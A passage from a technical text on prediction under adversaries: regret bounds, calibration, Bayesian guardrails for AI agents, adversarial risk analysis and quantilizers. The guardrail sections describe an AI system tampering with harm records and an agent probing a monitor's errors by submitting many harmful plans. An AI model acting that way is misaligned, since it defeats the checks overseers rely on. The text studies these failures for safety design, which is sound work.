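A mixture can also include infinitely many forecasters, such as one for every possible bias of a coin. No single bias then has a positive weight, so the bound above doesn't apply directly, but the cost still grows very slowly. The *Krichevsky–Trofimov* predictor averages over all biases with a prior that leans somewhat towards the extremes. After h heads in n tosses, it gives the next toss a probability of heads of

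(h + 1/2) / (n + 1)

On any sequence of n tosses, its loss exceeds that of the best fixed bias, chosen in hindsight, by at most

½ log₂ n + 1 bits

This is the two-symbol case of a bound in *Universal Coding on Infinite Alphabets* (2008). It comes to about 6 bits for a thousand tosses and 11 for a million.

Shtarkov found the smallest regret that any predictor can guarantee when it knows the length of the sequence in advance. The predictor that achieves it starts from the highest probability that any forecaster in the set gives each possible sequence. These maxima add up to more than 1, so dividing each by their sum, C, turns them into a probability distribution, called the *normalized maximum likelihood* distribution. Its regret is exactly log C on every sequence. Any other predictor must give at least one sequence a lower probability, because probabilities add up to 1, and its regret on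 that sequence is therefore higher than log C.

Suppose a coin is tossed twice. The best bias for two heads gives that sequence a probability of 1, and the same goes for two tails. For one head and one tail, in either order, the best bias is one half, which gives each sequence a probability of 1/4. These four probabilities add up to C = 2.5, so Shtarkov's distribution gives two heads and two tails a probability of 0.4 each and the two mixed sequences 0.1 each. Its regret is always log₂ 2.5, or about 1.32 bits. A Bayesian would make the same predictions if she gave a 30% probability to a two-headed coin, 30% to a two-tailed coin and 40% to a fair one. The minimax distribution is therefore a Bayesian mixture in this case, but its prior is not a realistic description of coins.

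For a thousand tosses, the regret in bits depends on the prior as follows:

| Predictor | 1,000 heads | 500 heads and 500 tails |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture with all biases equally likely | 9.97 | 4.66 |
| Krichevsky–Trofimov | 5.81 | 5.31 |
| Normalized maximum likelihood | 5.33 | 5.33 |

The connection with Bayesian mixtures also holds for data other than coin flips. *Bayesian Properties of Normalized Maximum Likelihood and its Fast Computation* (2014) expresses Shtarkov's solution exactly in terms of mixtures, and *Asymptotically Minimax Regret by Bayes Mixtures* (2024) studies mixtures whose worst-case regret approaches his value as the data grow. *Sequential Probability Assignment with Contexts* (2024) extends his sum to forecasters that receive additional information before each prediction.

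For some sets of forecasters, C grows so fast that the guarantee is worthless. If the set contains a separate forecaster for every possible sequence of n tosses, C is 2ⁿ. The bound then guarantees only that regret is at most n bits, which anyone can achieve by always saying one half. One of these forecasters is certain to be perfect, but if all have equal weight, the mixture can't use past tosses to predict the next one. *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors* (2020) shows that for some sets, even a mixture with the best possible prior falls behind the best predictor for the set by more than any constant.

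### What a small regret leaves out

The guarantee limits the mixture's loss only relative to the forecasters in its set. The agent that believed a fair coin landed heads either a quarter or three quarters of the time never loses more than one bit beyond the better of its two hypotheses. But over a thousand tosses, it typically loses about 190 bits more than a forecaster who always gives heads a probability of one half. An opponent can also exploit what the set leaves out. If he always picks the outcome to which the Krichevsky–Trofimov predictor gives the lower probability, he can produce a sequence that alternates between heads and tails. The predictor does almost as well on this sequence as the best fixed bias, but it never learns the alternation, because no fixed bias describes it.

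The guarantee also covers only the sequence that occurred. Suppose an agent that looks only one day ahead chooses between two plans every day. Two equally weighted forecasters agree that plan A yields 1, but one expects plan B to yield 1.5 and the other expects it to yield nothing. The agent expects 0.75 from plan B, so it always picks plan A. Both forecasters are right every day, the regret is zero bits, and the weights never change. If plan B would in fact yield 1.5, then after 10,000 days the agent has gained 5,000 less than it would have from plan B. As in Bayesian optimization, we can't infer anything about the true objective from a tiny regret on a proxy.

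Even on the realized sequence, a bound in bits limits how often the mixture can be badly wrong but not how much harm its errors do. Suppose one of the 1,024 forecasters always gives the actual outcome a probability of 1. Then the mixture can give the actual outcome a probability of one half or less on at most ten occasions. An adversary who controls the timing can make those errors happen when the agent has the most at stake.

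He may need only one of them. Suppose this forecaster is certain that a plan will end in disaster, while the other 1,023 are certain that it is safe. The mixture gives disaster a probability of 1/1,024. If the plan gains 1 when it succeeds and loses 1,000 when it fails, its expected value is about +0.02, so the agent goes ahead. When the disaster happens, the mixture incurs ten bits of log loss, exactly the permitted regret, and the agent loses 1,000 units of what it cares about. If the possible loss had been 2,000, the agent would have refused, but the log-loss bound holds in both cases.

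### Right-or-wrong scoring

Under log loss, a forecaster can hedge by giving each of two outcomes a probability of one half, but many decisions don't allow hedging. Suppose an agent must say "rain" or "dry" each day, and we count its errors. If the agent's method is deterministic, an adversary who knows the method can make every answer wrong. This applies to a Bayesian who always names the more probable outcome. After 10,000 days the Bayesian has made 10,000 errors, while always saying "rain" or always saying "dry", whichever does better, would have produced at most 5,000.

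Randomizing helps if the adversary must choose the outcome before he sees the random draw. Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues (1997), in *How to Use Expert Advice*, studied how many more errors an agent can expect to make than the best of its forecasters when it makes no assumption about how the outcomes arise. A standard method gives each forecaster a weight proportional to

exp(−η × number of errors so far)

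and follows one forecaster drawn at random according to these weights. With N forecasters and T rounds, the expected regret is at most

(ln N)/η + ηT/8

The first term is the cost of learning which forecaster is best, and the second is the cost of reacting to each day's result. The sum is smallest when η is √(8 ln N / T), which gives the bound

√((T/2) ln N)

With the two trivial forecasters and 10,000 days, this bound is 59 extra errors, so the agent's expected number of errors is at most about 5,059 instead of 10,000. With 1,024 forecasters, the bound is 186 extra errors over 10,000 days and 1,862 over a million. The total keeps growing, while the bound on extra log loss stays at ten bits, but the average per day goes to zero.

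The weights in this method resemble a posterior. With 1,024 forecasters and 10,000 days, each error reduces a forecaster's weight by about 7% relative to those that were right. A Bayesian would update the same way if she believed that every forecaster was right only 51.9% of the time. Even if she had excellent evidence that some are right 90% of the time, updating on that basis would make her react too strongly to results that an adversary can arrange. Her last step also differs from the method's, because she would follow the weighted majority, which gives the adversary the predictable answer it needs.

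The guarantee fails if the adversary can see the draw, since he can then contradict the answer as before. It also bounds only the expected number of errors over many rounds, so it does little to protect an agent that faces a single irreversible decision.

### Calibration against an unfriendly sky

A forecaster might also hope to be calibrated whatever happens, so that it rains on about 30% of the days for which she said 30%. Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) proves that a forecaster whose probabilities all come from one prior, updated by Bayes' rule, must believe with probability 1 that she will be calibrated in the long run. The theorem covers the days on which she says 30% and any other infinite selection of days, as long as she decides whether to include each day before she knows its outcome.

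Dawid regarded this as a problem for Bayesian theory. Suppose that every evening a forecaster states a temperature that she believes tomorrow's maximum has a 50% chance of exceeding. After several years, the maximum has exceeded her figure on 80% of days. Her prior made this record almost impossible, but it still assigns a 50% chance to the maximum exceeding her next figure. If she corrects for her record, she abandons the prior she claimed to hold. Dawid also gave the favourable case, which again requires realizability. If her model includes the process that produces the weather, and her prior does not rule it out, then her forecasts will be calibrated under fairly mild conditions.

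Oakes (1985) showed in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* that no prior guarantees calibration on every sequence. His construction makes the chance of rain depend on the forecast in a way that makes the forecasts wrong. Suppose it rains with probability 80% whenever the forecast is 50% or lower, and with probability 20% whenever it is higher. If the Bayesian repeats any forecast often, the long-run frequency of rain on those days will not match it. Telling her the rule in advance would not help, because no forecast equals the chance of rain it produces.

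An opponent who sees the forecast can do even more damage. In an example from *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (2022), the opponent makes the event happen exactly when the forecast is below 50%. Each forecast value then differs by at least 50 percentage points from how often the event happens when that value is forecast.

Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that a forecaster who may randomize can be calibrated on every sequence. This holds even if an opponent who knows her method and past forecasts chooses the weather, as long as he chooses each day's weather before seeing that day's forecast. Hart (2022) reports in *Calibrated Forecasts* that the paper took seven years to appear because several journals rejected it without review on the grounds that the result could not be true.

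Hart's own proof starts with an easier problem, in which the forecaster knows the strategy, possibly random, of a "rainmaker" who controls the weather. Each day she can work out the probability of rain, round it to the nearest point on a grid and announce the result. Over enough days, she will be nearly calibrated. She therefore has a good reply to each of the rainmaker's strategies, and the minimax theorem of game theory implies that she has one randomized strategy that is good against all of them. With that strategy, her expected calibration error is at most 1/N after N³ days, or 10% after a thousand days and 1% after a million.

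Hart's argument proves that such a strategy exists but does not construct one, although others have given explicit methods. A little randomness may be enough: *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting* (2008) describes earlier work in which the forecaster computes a deterministic forecast and only rounds it at random to a nearby value. Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Faster online calibration without randomization*, remove the randomness by changing the test. Their forecaster announces two nearby probabilities, and the judge uses whichever is closer to the outcome.

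Researchers are still working out how fast the error can shrink. Hart's bound implies a total error of order T^(2/3) over T days. That rate stood for more than two decades, until a 2025 proof lowered the exponent by an unspecified amount. *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$* (Dai and Fishelson, 2026) gives the first explicit improvement, to about T^0.6629. Ignoring constants, that would reduce the total error after a million days by about 5%.

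Even guaranteed calibration protects poorly against selection. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 10,000 plans a 1% risk of disaster, and 100 of them end in disaster, so she is perfectly calibrated. If those 100 plans also promise the highest profits, an agent that picks the 100 plans with the highest promised profits will pick every disaster. Dawid's theorem covers this selection, because the agent knows the promised profits in advance, but it shows only that a Bayesian would be certain of being calibrated on the selected plans. The basic form of Foster and Vohra's result guarantees actual calibration, but only across all plans given the same forecast, so it doesn't cover this selection.

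### A guardrail built on the posterior

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose using the posterior to address rare disasters directly. Their *guardrail* checks each action that an AI system proposes and blocks it if the risk of harm may be too high. Averaging over theories can understate this risk, as with the plan that only one forecaster in 1,024 recognized as disastrous. So the guardrail uses the highest risk under any theory that is still plausible, which is safe if the true theory remains among them.

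Bengio and colleagues prove that it probably will. Let W be 1 divided by the posterior probability of the true theory. When an observation z arrives, Bayes' rule multiplies W by m(z)/p(z), where p(z) is the probability of z under the true theory and m(z) is its probability under the whole mixture. If the true theory really does generate the observations, the expected value of that factor is

Σ p(z) × m(z)/p(z) = Σ m(z) ≤ 1

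where the sums run over the observations that the true theory allows. On average, then, W never rises. *Ville's inequality* states that a non-negative quantity with this property has a probability of at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value. For W to do so, the posterior of the true theory would have to fall to δ times its prior. Therefore

P(the posterior of the true theory ever falls below δ × its prior) ≤ δ

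The paper compares W to a share price. If you can't expect to profit by holding a share, the chance that it ever rises twentyfold is at most one in twenty. Otherwise you could buy it, sell if it reached that price, and make money on average.

The bound applies at all times at once, and the observations need not be independent. It is also nearly the best possible. Suppose the true theory has a prior of 1% and assigns the first observation a probability of 5%, while its only rival assigns it 100%. With probability 5%, that observation occurs and the posterior of the true theory falls to about 0.05%. It stays there if the two theories assign the same probabilities to all later observations.

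To build the list, the guardrail ranks theories by posterior probability and keeps each one that holds at least a share α of the combined probability of itself and all theories ranked above it. If α is below δ times the prior of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory is always on the list, so the highest risk that any listed theory assigns is never below the true risk. With 1,024 equally likely theories and a δ of 5%, α must be below 1/20,480. This guardrail would have blocked the plan that one forecaster in 1,024 considered disastrous, along with every other plan that any of them considered disastrous.

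### How cautious the guardrail has to be

Bengio and colleagues tested this in a simulated game with ten possible actions. The reward for each action depended on its known features and on a hidden string of ten binary digits. The 1,024 possible strings were equally likely at the start. If a reward exceeded a threshold, the game "exploded" and ended. The game imitated a conflict between profit and safety, because the most rewarding actions were also the most dangerous. Each game lasted at most 25 rounds, and the researchers ran 10,000 games for each setting.

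With α close to zero, as the guarantee requires, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but little reward. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed about as well as a guardrail that averaged the risk over all theories, sometimes with more explosions and less reward and sometimes the reverse.

For larger values of α, the guardrail's estimate exceeded the true risk more often than the theorem guarantees, but mostly because it overestimated the risk of fairly safe actions. For actions with a true risk of 50%, which a search for high rewards would favour in this game, its estimate was usually too low. Checking its record across all actions would not have revealed this.

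The theorem assumes that the true theory has a positive prior and that the observations come from that theory. Choosing α also requires some idea of how large that prior is. Suppose the battery buyer's prior for a bad lot is 50%, and the lot is bad. If she draws batteries at random, the probability that her posterior for a bad lot ever falls to 0.28% or lower is at most 0.56%. A seller who shows her ten working batteries produces that fall every time. The bound doesn't apply in that case because her hypothesis of a bad lot assumes random draws.

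The harm records raise a similar difficulty. One theory may predict when harm occurs, and another when someone records harm, whether or not it occurred. As long as the records are accurate, the two theories make the same predictions, so no data can distinguish them. If an AI system tampers with the records, the new data will favour the second theory, and the first may lose most of its weight. Bengio and colleagues note that both theories will probably still be on the list before the first act of tampering. The guardrail can therefore block that act if the true theory counts tampering itself as harm. If the first act succeeds, however, the guardrail may not be able to block later ones.

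### Proposals since 2025

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) includes a guardrail of this type in its larger proposal for Scientist AI, a system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. The system would estimate the probability that another system's proposed action leads to harm. The paper also suggests rejecting questions with extremely improbable premises, because the estimates are unreliable for such questions.

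*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops the predictor in more detail. Its training data would usually record a statement as "someone claimed this", with who said it and when, rather than as a fact. A Bayesian trained on such records would have to explain why people make the claims they do, which naive conditioning ignores. The paper still requires that nobody with hostile intent has selected the training data. Its safety guarantee is also relative to the posterior, so it does not establish that the data are sufficient to recognize a real danger. The 2024 theorem instead bounded the risk under the true theory, but had to assume that the theory was in the prior.

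*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) describes a Bayesian agent that normally follows the policy with the highest expected reward, but blocks that policy whenever the expected reward under its mixture falls to −1 or below. The paper proves that blocking happens at moments that a sufficiently short computer program could single out. At such moments, the mixture gives substantial weight to theories in which the past no longer predicts the future, including some that predict negative rewards. The paper interprets blocking as a response to "unknown unknowns". However, no program can always determine whether the condition for blocking holds.

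In practice, a guardrail would use a neural network to approximate the posterior. The 2024 paper lists as an open problem how to ensure that the agent proposing actions has not learned to exploit the network's errors. According to the 2026 argument for the predictor's safety, training is unlikely to produce a predictor that underestimates harm in a coordinated way across many questions. The argument does not cover uncoordinated errors caused by limited data or computing power, but an agent searching for a way past the guardrail can exploit those too. If the guardrail wrongly approves one harmful plan in 100,000 and the agent submits a million of them, about ten will pass.

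## Modelling the opponent or solving the game

The guarantees for medians and mixture predictors hold whatever the opponent wants. An agent that knows something about the opponent's aims may do better by predicting its actions, but the opponent may be predicting the agent too. A Bayesian handles this by assigning probabilities to the opponent's actions and maximizing expected utility. A game theorist looks for a pair of strategies that neither side would want to change. The two methods can recommend different choices and require different knowledge about the opponent.

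### One guard for two sites

A defender has one guard for two sites, A and B, and an attacker is about to strike one of the sites. If he strikes the unguarded site, she loses 10 if it is A and 6 if it is B. She loses nothing if he strikes the guarded site. Six of the last eight attacks were on A. She starts with no view about which site he prefers, so she uses a standard Bayesian estimate that adds one to each count. This gives a probability of (6 + 1)/(8 + 2) = 0.7 that he will strike A.

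With that belief, her expected loss is 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 if she guards A and 0.7 × 10 = 7 if she guards B. She therefore guards A, as she would whenever she put the probability of an attack on A above 0.375. She has no reason to randomize, because any mix has an expected loss between 1.8 and 7. But an attacker who learns that she always guards A will strike B, and she will lose 6 every time.

She can limit the damage by guarding A with probability x and keeping the result of the draw secret. Her average loss is then

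- 10(1 − x) if he strikes A
- 6x if he strikes B

The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at x = 0.625. This is her minimax strategy, and it loses 3.75 on average whatever the attacker does. Von Neumann proved in 1928 that such a solution exists for two-player games in which one side gains what the other loses. According to *Computational Efficiency in Multivariate Adversarial Risk Analysis Models* (2021), this proof is why people often call him the founder of game theory.

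Collecting more data may not help her. Suppose she keeps updating her counts and the attacker can work out her estimate. He strikes B nine times before her probability for A falls below 0.375 and she moves the guard to B. Then he strikes A. If he always strikes the unguarded site, her estimate settles near 0.375 and she loses 7.5 per attack on average, twice the minimax loss. Her model treats each attack as an independent draw with a fixed probability, so it includes no hypothesis in which he reacts to her. A forecaster who never randomizes is exposed in the same way.

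### What the defender should have believed

The estimate of 0.7 may describe the attacker's past behaviour accurately. The defender's mistake was to use the same probability whichever site she guarded. If he can see the guard, she needs two probabilities of an attack on A, 0 if the guard is at A and 1 if the guard is at B. Her expected loss is then 6 if she guards A and 10 if she guards B. She still guards A, but now her expected loss is correct. Like the judge who understood the prosecutor's investigation, she has accurate beliefs, but her opponent still gets what he wants. She can also work out that hiding the guard would save her up to 2.25 per attack, the difference between 6 and 3.75.

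If he knows her method but can't see the draw, she can predict his reply to every value of x. Her expected loss is lowest at x = 0.625, so a Bayesian with an accurate model of this attacker randomizes exactly as a game theorist would.

She may not know whether he can predict her. Let r be the probability that he knows her method, and suppose that otherwise he strikes A 70% of the time. If she always guards A, her expected loss is

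r × 6 + (1 − r) × 1.8 = 1.8 + 4.2r

This is below 3.75 as long as r is below about 0.46, so always guarding A is her best policy below that threshold and the minimax mix is best above it. A Bayesian can therefore justify either policy, depending on a probability that she may learn too late from the attacks.

### What equilibrium play requires

An encyclopedia article titled *Game Theory* describes a *Nash equilibrium* informally as a situation in which every player's action is optimal given her beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct. If ψ_D and ψ_A are the expected utilities of the defender and the attacker, the strategies d* and a* are in equilibrium when

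ψ_D(d*, a*) ≥ ψ_D(d, a*) for every defence d

ψ_A(d*, a*) ≥ ψ_A(d*, a) for every attack a

No fixed pair of choices satisfies both conditions in the two-site game, because one side would always want to switch. If the attacker gains whatever the defender loses, then in equilibrium the defender guards A with probability 0.625 and the attacker strikes A with probability 0.375. The attacker strikes the less valuable site more often because A is better guarded.

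At 0.375 she expects to lose 3.75 wherever she puts the guard, so on expected utility alone she has no reason to choose 0.625 over any other mix. The exact proportion matters only because any other would give him a reason to change his behaviour. Someone who thinks of a strategy purely as the best response to a belief will find this unsatisfying.

The attacker may also value the sites differently from the defender. If A is worth 4 to him and B is worth 6, he is indifferent between them when 4(1 − x) = 6x, so in equilibrium she guards A with probability 0.4. Her mix now depends only on his values, not on her own losses. If he actually values the sites as she does, he will strike A once he learns her method, and she will lose 6 on average.

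Equilibrium analysis usually assumes *common knowledge* of such values, meaning that each player knows them, knows that the other knows them, and so on without end. John Harsanyi relaxed this assumption in the late 1960s by giving each player a *type*, known only to that player, which determines the player's values and beliefs. In a *Bayes–Nash equilibrium*, every type of every player chooses the action that does best on average over the types the other players might be.

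Suppose half of all attackers are fanatics who always strike A, while the rest value the sites as the defender does. Then at least half of the attacks are on A, which is above her threshold of 0.375, so she always guards A. The other attackers all strike B, so she loses 3 on average, which is less than the minimax loss.

But the players must still agree on the probabilities of the types, and this agreement must be common knowledge. If only 10% of attackers are fanatics, and the other attackers know that she believes the share is 50%, her average loss is 5.4. Rios and Rios Insua, in *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, consider this requirement unrealistic because opponents would have to disclose their private beliefs to one another. Methods for solving such games without a shared prior exist, but *Insider threat modeling* (2019) reports that they are not widely used.

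### Kadane and Larkey against Harsanyi

In *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* (1982), Kadane and Larkey proposed to do without equilibrium. According to *Prediction, Bayesian Deliberation and Correlated Equilibrium* (1998), they argued that a player should maximize expected utility given her probabilities for the other players' moves, and that no standard of Bayesian rationality prescribes how she should form those probabilities. Whether the other players are rational, or think that she is, is an empirical question.

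On this view, some of game theory's main distinctions no longer matter. The defender's choice depends only on how likely an attack on A is, so it makes no difference to her whether the attacker gains exactly what she loses. Kadane and Larkey thought the distinction between single and repeated games became more important. In the two-site game, repeated attacks give the defender evidence about her opponent. Spohn, in *How to Make Sense of Game Theory*, likewise regards other people's behaviour as part of the outside world, to which a player should assign probabilities.

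In his reply, *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, Harsanyi objected that this discards the important information that the players are rational and expect each other to be. If both players in the two-site game are rational and know all the payoffs and each other's beliefs, the defender can't keep a belief of 0.7. A rational defender with that belief guards A, so a rational attacker who knows this strikes B, which makes the belief false. Only a belief of 0.375 avoids this contradiction. Harsanyi added that game theory can help people form reasonable expectations even when they don't expect each other to be completely rational.

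A Bayesian can answer that she is free to condition on her opponent's rationality, as she would on any other evidence. But to do so, she must work out what a rational opponent would do when he knows that she is rational too, which is the problem that equilibrium was meant to solve. Sugden (1991) finds it puzzling that in game theory a player is supposed to treat her opponent's acts as states of nature while also recognizing that he is rational in the same sense as she is.

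The defender's records give Kadane and Larkey some support. An attacker who struck A with the equilibrium probability of 0.375 would have only about a 4% chance of hitting it six or more times out of eight, so this one probably isn't playing the equilibrium. But if he expected her to count his attacks, he could have produced the same record on purpose. A later contribution to the debate, *Note—On Choosing Between Rev. Bayes and Prof. Von Neumann*, called the two approaches "virtually first cousins" but said their differences mattered for managers' decisions.

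### Simulating the attacker

Kadane and Larkey left open where the probabilities should come from. *Adversarial risk analysis* (ARA), which Rios Insua, Rios and Banks (2009), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis*, introduced, derives them from a model of the opponent's own decision. The defender's calculation has four steps:

1. Assign probability distributions to everything she doesn't know about the attacker's decision: how much he values each outcome, how likely he thinks each attack is to succeed, and what he expects her to do.
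2. Draw one set of values and beliefs from these distributions, and find the attack that maximizes his expected utility.
3. Repeat this many times. The share of draws in which an attack comes out best is her probability for that attack.
4. Choose the defence with the highest expected utility under these probabilities.

If U_A and Π_A are the randomly drawn values and beliefs, the probability of attack a is

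π_D(a) = P(a maximizes Σ_d U_A(d, a) Π_A(d))

Suppose the defender is sure that A is worth 10 to the attacker, but thinks that B could be worth anything from 0 to 10. She doesn't know how likely he thinks she is to guard A, so she treats every value of that probability, q, as equally likely. In each random draw of q and the value of B, he strikes A if 10(1 − q) exceeds q times the value of B. This happens in about 69% of draws, close to the 70% she got from her records. She guards A and expects to lose about 1.8.

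If the attacker can observe the defence before he attacks, the defender simulates his reply to each possible defence separately. *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (Banks, Gallego and colleagues, 2020) proves that adversarial risk analysis (ARA) then gives the same answer as a Bayes–Nash equilibrium, with each draw in the simulation corresponding to an attacker type. ARA lets the defender construct the distribution of types from what she knows. When the players move simultaneously, the two methods may give different answers.

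Rios and Rios Insua work through whether to put undercover marshals on all flights in the United States. Their imagined defender thinks a threat has an 80% chance of coming from terrorists who analyse her decision, and a 20% chance of coming from a group she knows less about. In 10,000 simulated decisions for each group, the first chose to attempt a hijacking 84% of the time and the second 39%, for a weighted average of 75%. On a utility scale from 0 to 100, using marshals scored 74.0 and not using them scored 45.9.

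The defender doesn't need a precise forecast here. With the utilities in the example, marshals are the better choice whenever the probability of a hijacking attempt is above about 31%. ARA is most useful in such cases, where any plausible model of the opponent leads to the same decision.

### Where "I think that you think" stops

The third item in the first step, what the attacker expects the defender to do, is the hardest to specify. If he predicts her choice by analysing her decision, she must model his analysis, which includes his model of her model of him. Assuming common knowledge ends this regress, but in ARA the analyst has to decide where to stop.

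Rios and Rios Insua keep adding levels for as long as the defender has information to put into the next one. They then assign a distribution that expresses ignorance and check whether the recommendation depends on it. In the marshals example, the defender models how the better-informed terrorists see her utilities, then what they think she believes about their plans. She has no information about that second level, so she treats every probability as equally likely.

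The same check would show the defender of the two sites that her choice depends on the distribution she assumes for q. Her uniform distribution led her to guard A. If she supposes instead that the attacker thinks a guard at A is at least 60% likely, with q uniform from 0.6 to 1, he strikes A in only 28% of draws and she should guard B.

If she reasons further ahead, the recommendation alternates between guarding A and guarding B. An attacker who foresees that she will guard A strikes B, so she should guard B, but an attacker who foresees that strikes A, so she should guard A. If he reasons one step further than she expects, she loses 6 or 10, compared with 3.75 for the minimax mix.

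Banks and colleagues cite experiments in which people rarely went beyond the second level, except in highly structured games such as chess. Someone at that level assumes that the opponent is modelling a person who doesn't think strategically. These results may justify stopping early with human opponents, but they are weak evidence of where a computer program would stop.

They also suggest spreading probability over several ways the opponent might decide. Suppose the defender assigns a probability of one third to each of three attackers: one who plays the equilibrium, one who strikes A 70% of the time as before, and one who foresees a guard at A and strikes B. Her probability of an attack on A is then about 0.36, just below her threshold for guarding A, so she guards B. None of these three attackers reacts to this final choice, and an attacker who foresaw it would strike A.

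### Classifiers that allow for an attacker

Researchers have tested opponent models on classifiers, such as programs that detect malicious software. An attacker disguises a program x as x′, and the classifier sees only x′. *Adversarial classification* (2018) points out that under common knowledge, the defender could work out with certainty which programs the attacker would turn into x′. ARA replaces that certainty with a probability distribution over the possible original programs.

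*Protecting Classifiers From Attacks* (Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues, 2020) estimates this distribution by simulation. It draws a program from clean data and, if the program is malicious, draws values and beliefs for the attacker and computes how he would disguise it. It keeps the program only if the result closely resembles x′. The classifier then averages its predictions over the programs kept.

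In their test, the classifier had to label programs as harmless or as one of three kinds of malware, using 76 yes-or-no features. It was right about 68% of the time on unaltered programs. When the attacker could change one feature of each malicious program, accuracy fell to 52%. Simulating the attacker raised it to 66%.

A cruder defence treated every program that differed from x′ by one feature as an equally likely original. Its accuracy was also 52%, so allowing for an attack without modelling the attacker's reasons did not improve accuracy in this test. But the comparison favours ARA, because Gallego and colleagues centred the defender's distributions on the attacker's true values and beliefs. The result shows how much an accurate opponent model can recover, but not how quickly the benefit shrinks as the model becomes less accurate.

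*A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* tests related defences on Bayesian neural networks that recognize handwritten digits. One approach is to infer the original image when an altered one arrives, as in the malware test. The other is to train the network on simulated attacks. Ordinary *adversarial training* does this with a single predictable attack for each image, whereas the Bayesian version draws attacks at random to represent uncertainty about the attacker. The table gives results against an attack that adjusts the image in 50 steps:

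| Defence | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy on altered images | Average log loss on altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 6% | 16.3 |
| Adversarial training with a one-step attack | 87% | 14% | 14.9 |
| The same, with random noise added to the attack | 96% | 67% | 3.6 |
| Training on a random mixture of attacks | 97% | 70% | 2.9 |
| Inferring the original image | 89% | 81% | 4.1 |

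The second and third defences both trained on equal numbers of attacked and unaltered images, so the large difference between them comes from the noise. Neither had trained on the 50-step attack, which suggests that a broad enough model of the opponent can help even if it is inexact. The pattern was similar for predicting wine quality. Under attack, the typical error of an undefended network rose from 0.75 to 15.2, while the error of a network trained on a mixture of attacks rose only from 0.74 to 1.09.

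The defended networks were still overconfident about altered digits. Giving each of the ten digits a probability of 10% would produce a log loss of 2.3, which is better than any network in the table. The network trained on a mixture of attacks identified the right digit 70% of the time, but it gave its wrong answers such high probabilities that its log loss was still worse than 2.3.

A defender who expects too many attacks also loses accuracy on unaltered images. When the noisy one-step defence was trained only on attacked images, its accuracy on unaltered ones fell from 96% to 84%. Inferring the original image was the most accurate defence against the 50-step attack, but it required access to the training data and a lot of computation for every new image.

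### What each approach loses when its assumptions fail

The two-site game allows a direct comparison. Suppose the defender believes that A is worth 4 to the attacker and B is worth 6, and that he will learn her method before he strikes. Her best policy is then to guard A slightly more than 40% of the time, say 41%, so that he just prefers B. This policy and the two from earlier have the following average losses:

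| Where she puts the guard | He strikes A 70% of the time, whatever she does | He knows her method and values the sites as she does | He knows her method and values A at 4 and B at 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always at A | 1.8 | 6 | 6 |
| At A 62.5% of the time | 3.75 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| At A 41% of the time | 4.9 | 5.9 | 2.5 |

A defender who used ARA with an accurate model of the attacker would choose the policy with the lowest loss in every column. With the wrong model, she can lose more than three times what she expected. Banks and colleagues compare ARA to asking a boss for a raise, where an employee who has misjudged how the boss thinks will probably be disappointed. Even with the wrong model, a defender who gives every attack some probability has one weak guarantee: she will never choose a defence that another defence beats against every attack.

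The defender needs no model of the attacker to use the minimax policy, but against an attacker who ignores her, she loses about twice as much as necessary. Banks and colleagues criticize game theory for such "pessimistic and expensive" solutions, since many opponents are less ruthless or less calculating than the theory assumes. The defender must also know her own losses and keep the draw secret. If the attacker can see where the guard is, he always strikes the other site, and she loses 7.5 on average under the minimax policy, compared with 6 if she always guards A.

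The 41% policy is the equilibrium solution for an attacker with known values, and it fails when the assumed values are wrong. Banks and colleagues report that ARA solutions tend to be more robust than Nash equilibria because ARA accounts for uncertainty about the attacker's values, while Nash equilibria rest on single estimates of them. In the two-site game, even a small chance that the attacker values the sites as the defender does would raise the expected loss of the 41% policy, and a large enough chance would lead the defender to choose the minimax mix.

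She can also compromise between her model and the worst case. If she guards A 75% of the time, she loses at most 4.5 on average, as long as the draw stays secret. Against the attacker who strikes A 70% of the time, she loses 3.1 on average, instead of the 3.75 she would lose by guarding A 62.5% of the time. How far she moves from 62.5% towards 100% depends on how much she trusts her model of him.

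## Random choice from a trusted distribution

The defender of the two sites could work out her best mix because she knew what she would lose at each. An agent choosing among millions of plans may have no idea which of them would do harm that its proxy leaves out. It may still have a source of plans that are rarely harmful, such as the things a careful person would do. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed in 2015 that an agent could rely on such a source by choosing as follows:

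1. Take a base distribution p over actions that is safe on average.
2. Rank the actions by proxy score.
3. Keep the highest-scoring actions that together make up a fraction q of the base probability.
4. Pick one of these at random, in proportion to its base probability.

She called this agent a *quantilizer*. If q is 1, it copies the base distribution, and as q shrinks towards zero, it becomes a maximizer restricted to actions that the base distribution sometimes takes. An agent could approximate a quantilizer with q = 0.001 by drawing 10,000 actions from the base distribution, scoring them all and picking one of the best ten at random.

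### A bound for every cost function

Let Q(a) be the probability that the quantilizer takes action a. Discarding the other actions makes each remaining one at most 1/q times as likely as before:

Q(a) ≤ p(a)/q

If c(a) is the hidden cost of an action and is never negative, multiplying both sides by it and adding up over all actions gives

Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ p(a) c(a)

The quantilizer's expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. If one in a million actions drawn from the base distribution leads to disaster and q is 0.001, each choice the quantilizer makes has at most a one in a thousand chance of causing disaster.

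The derivation's only assumption about c is that it is never negative, so the bound holds even if an adversary who knows the agent's method decides which actions are disastrous. The worst he can do is place all the disasters among the top-scoring thousandth of actions, which makes the rate exactly one in a thousand. Against a maximizer, he would need to make only the top-scoring action disastrous. The bound does require that he, like the attacker of the two sites, make his choice before he sees the random draw.

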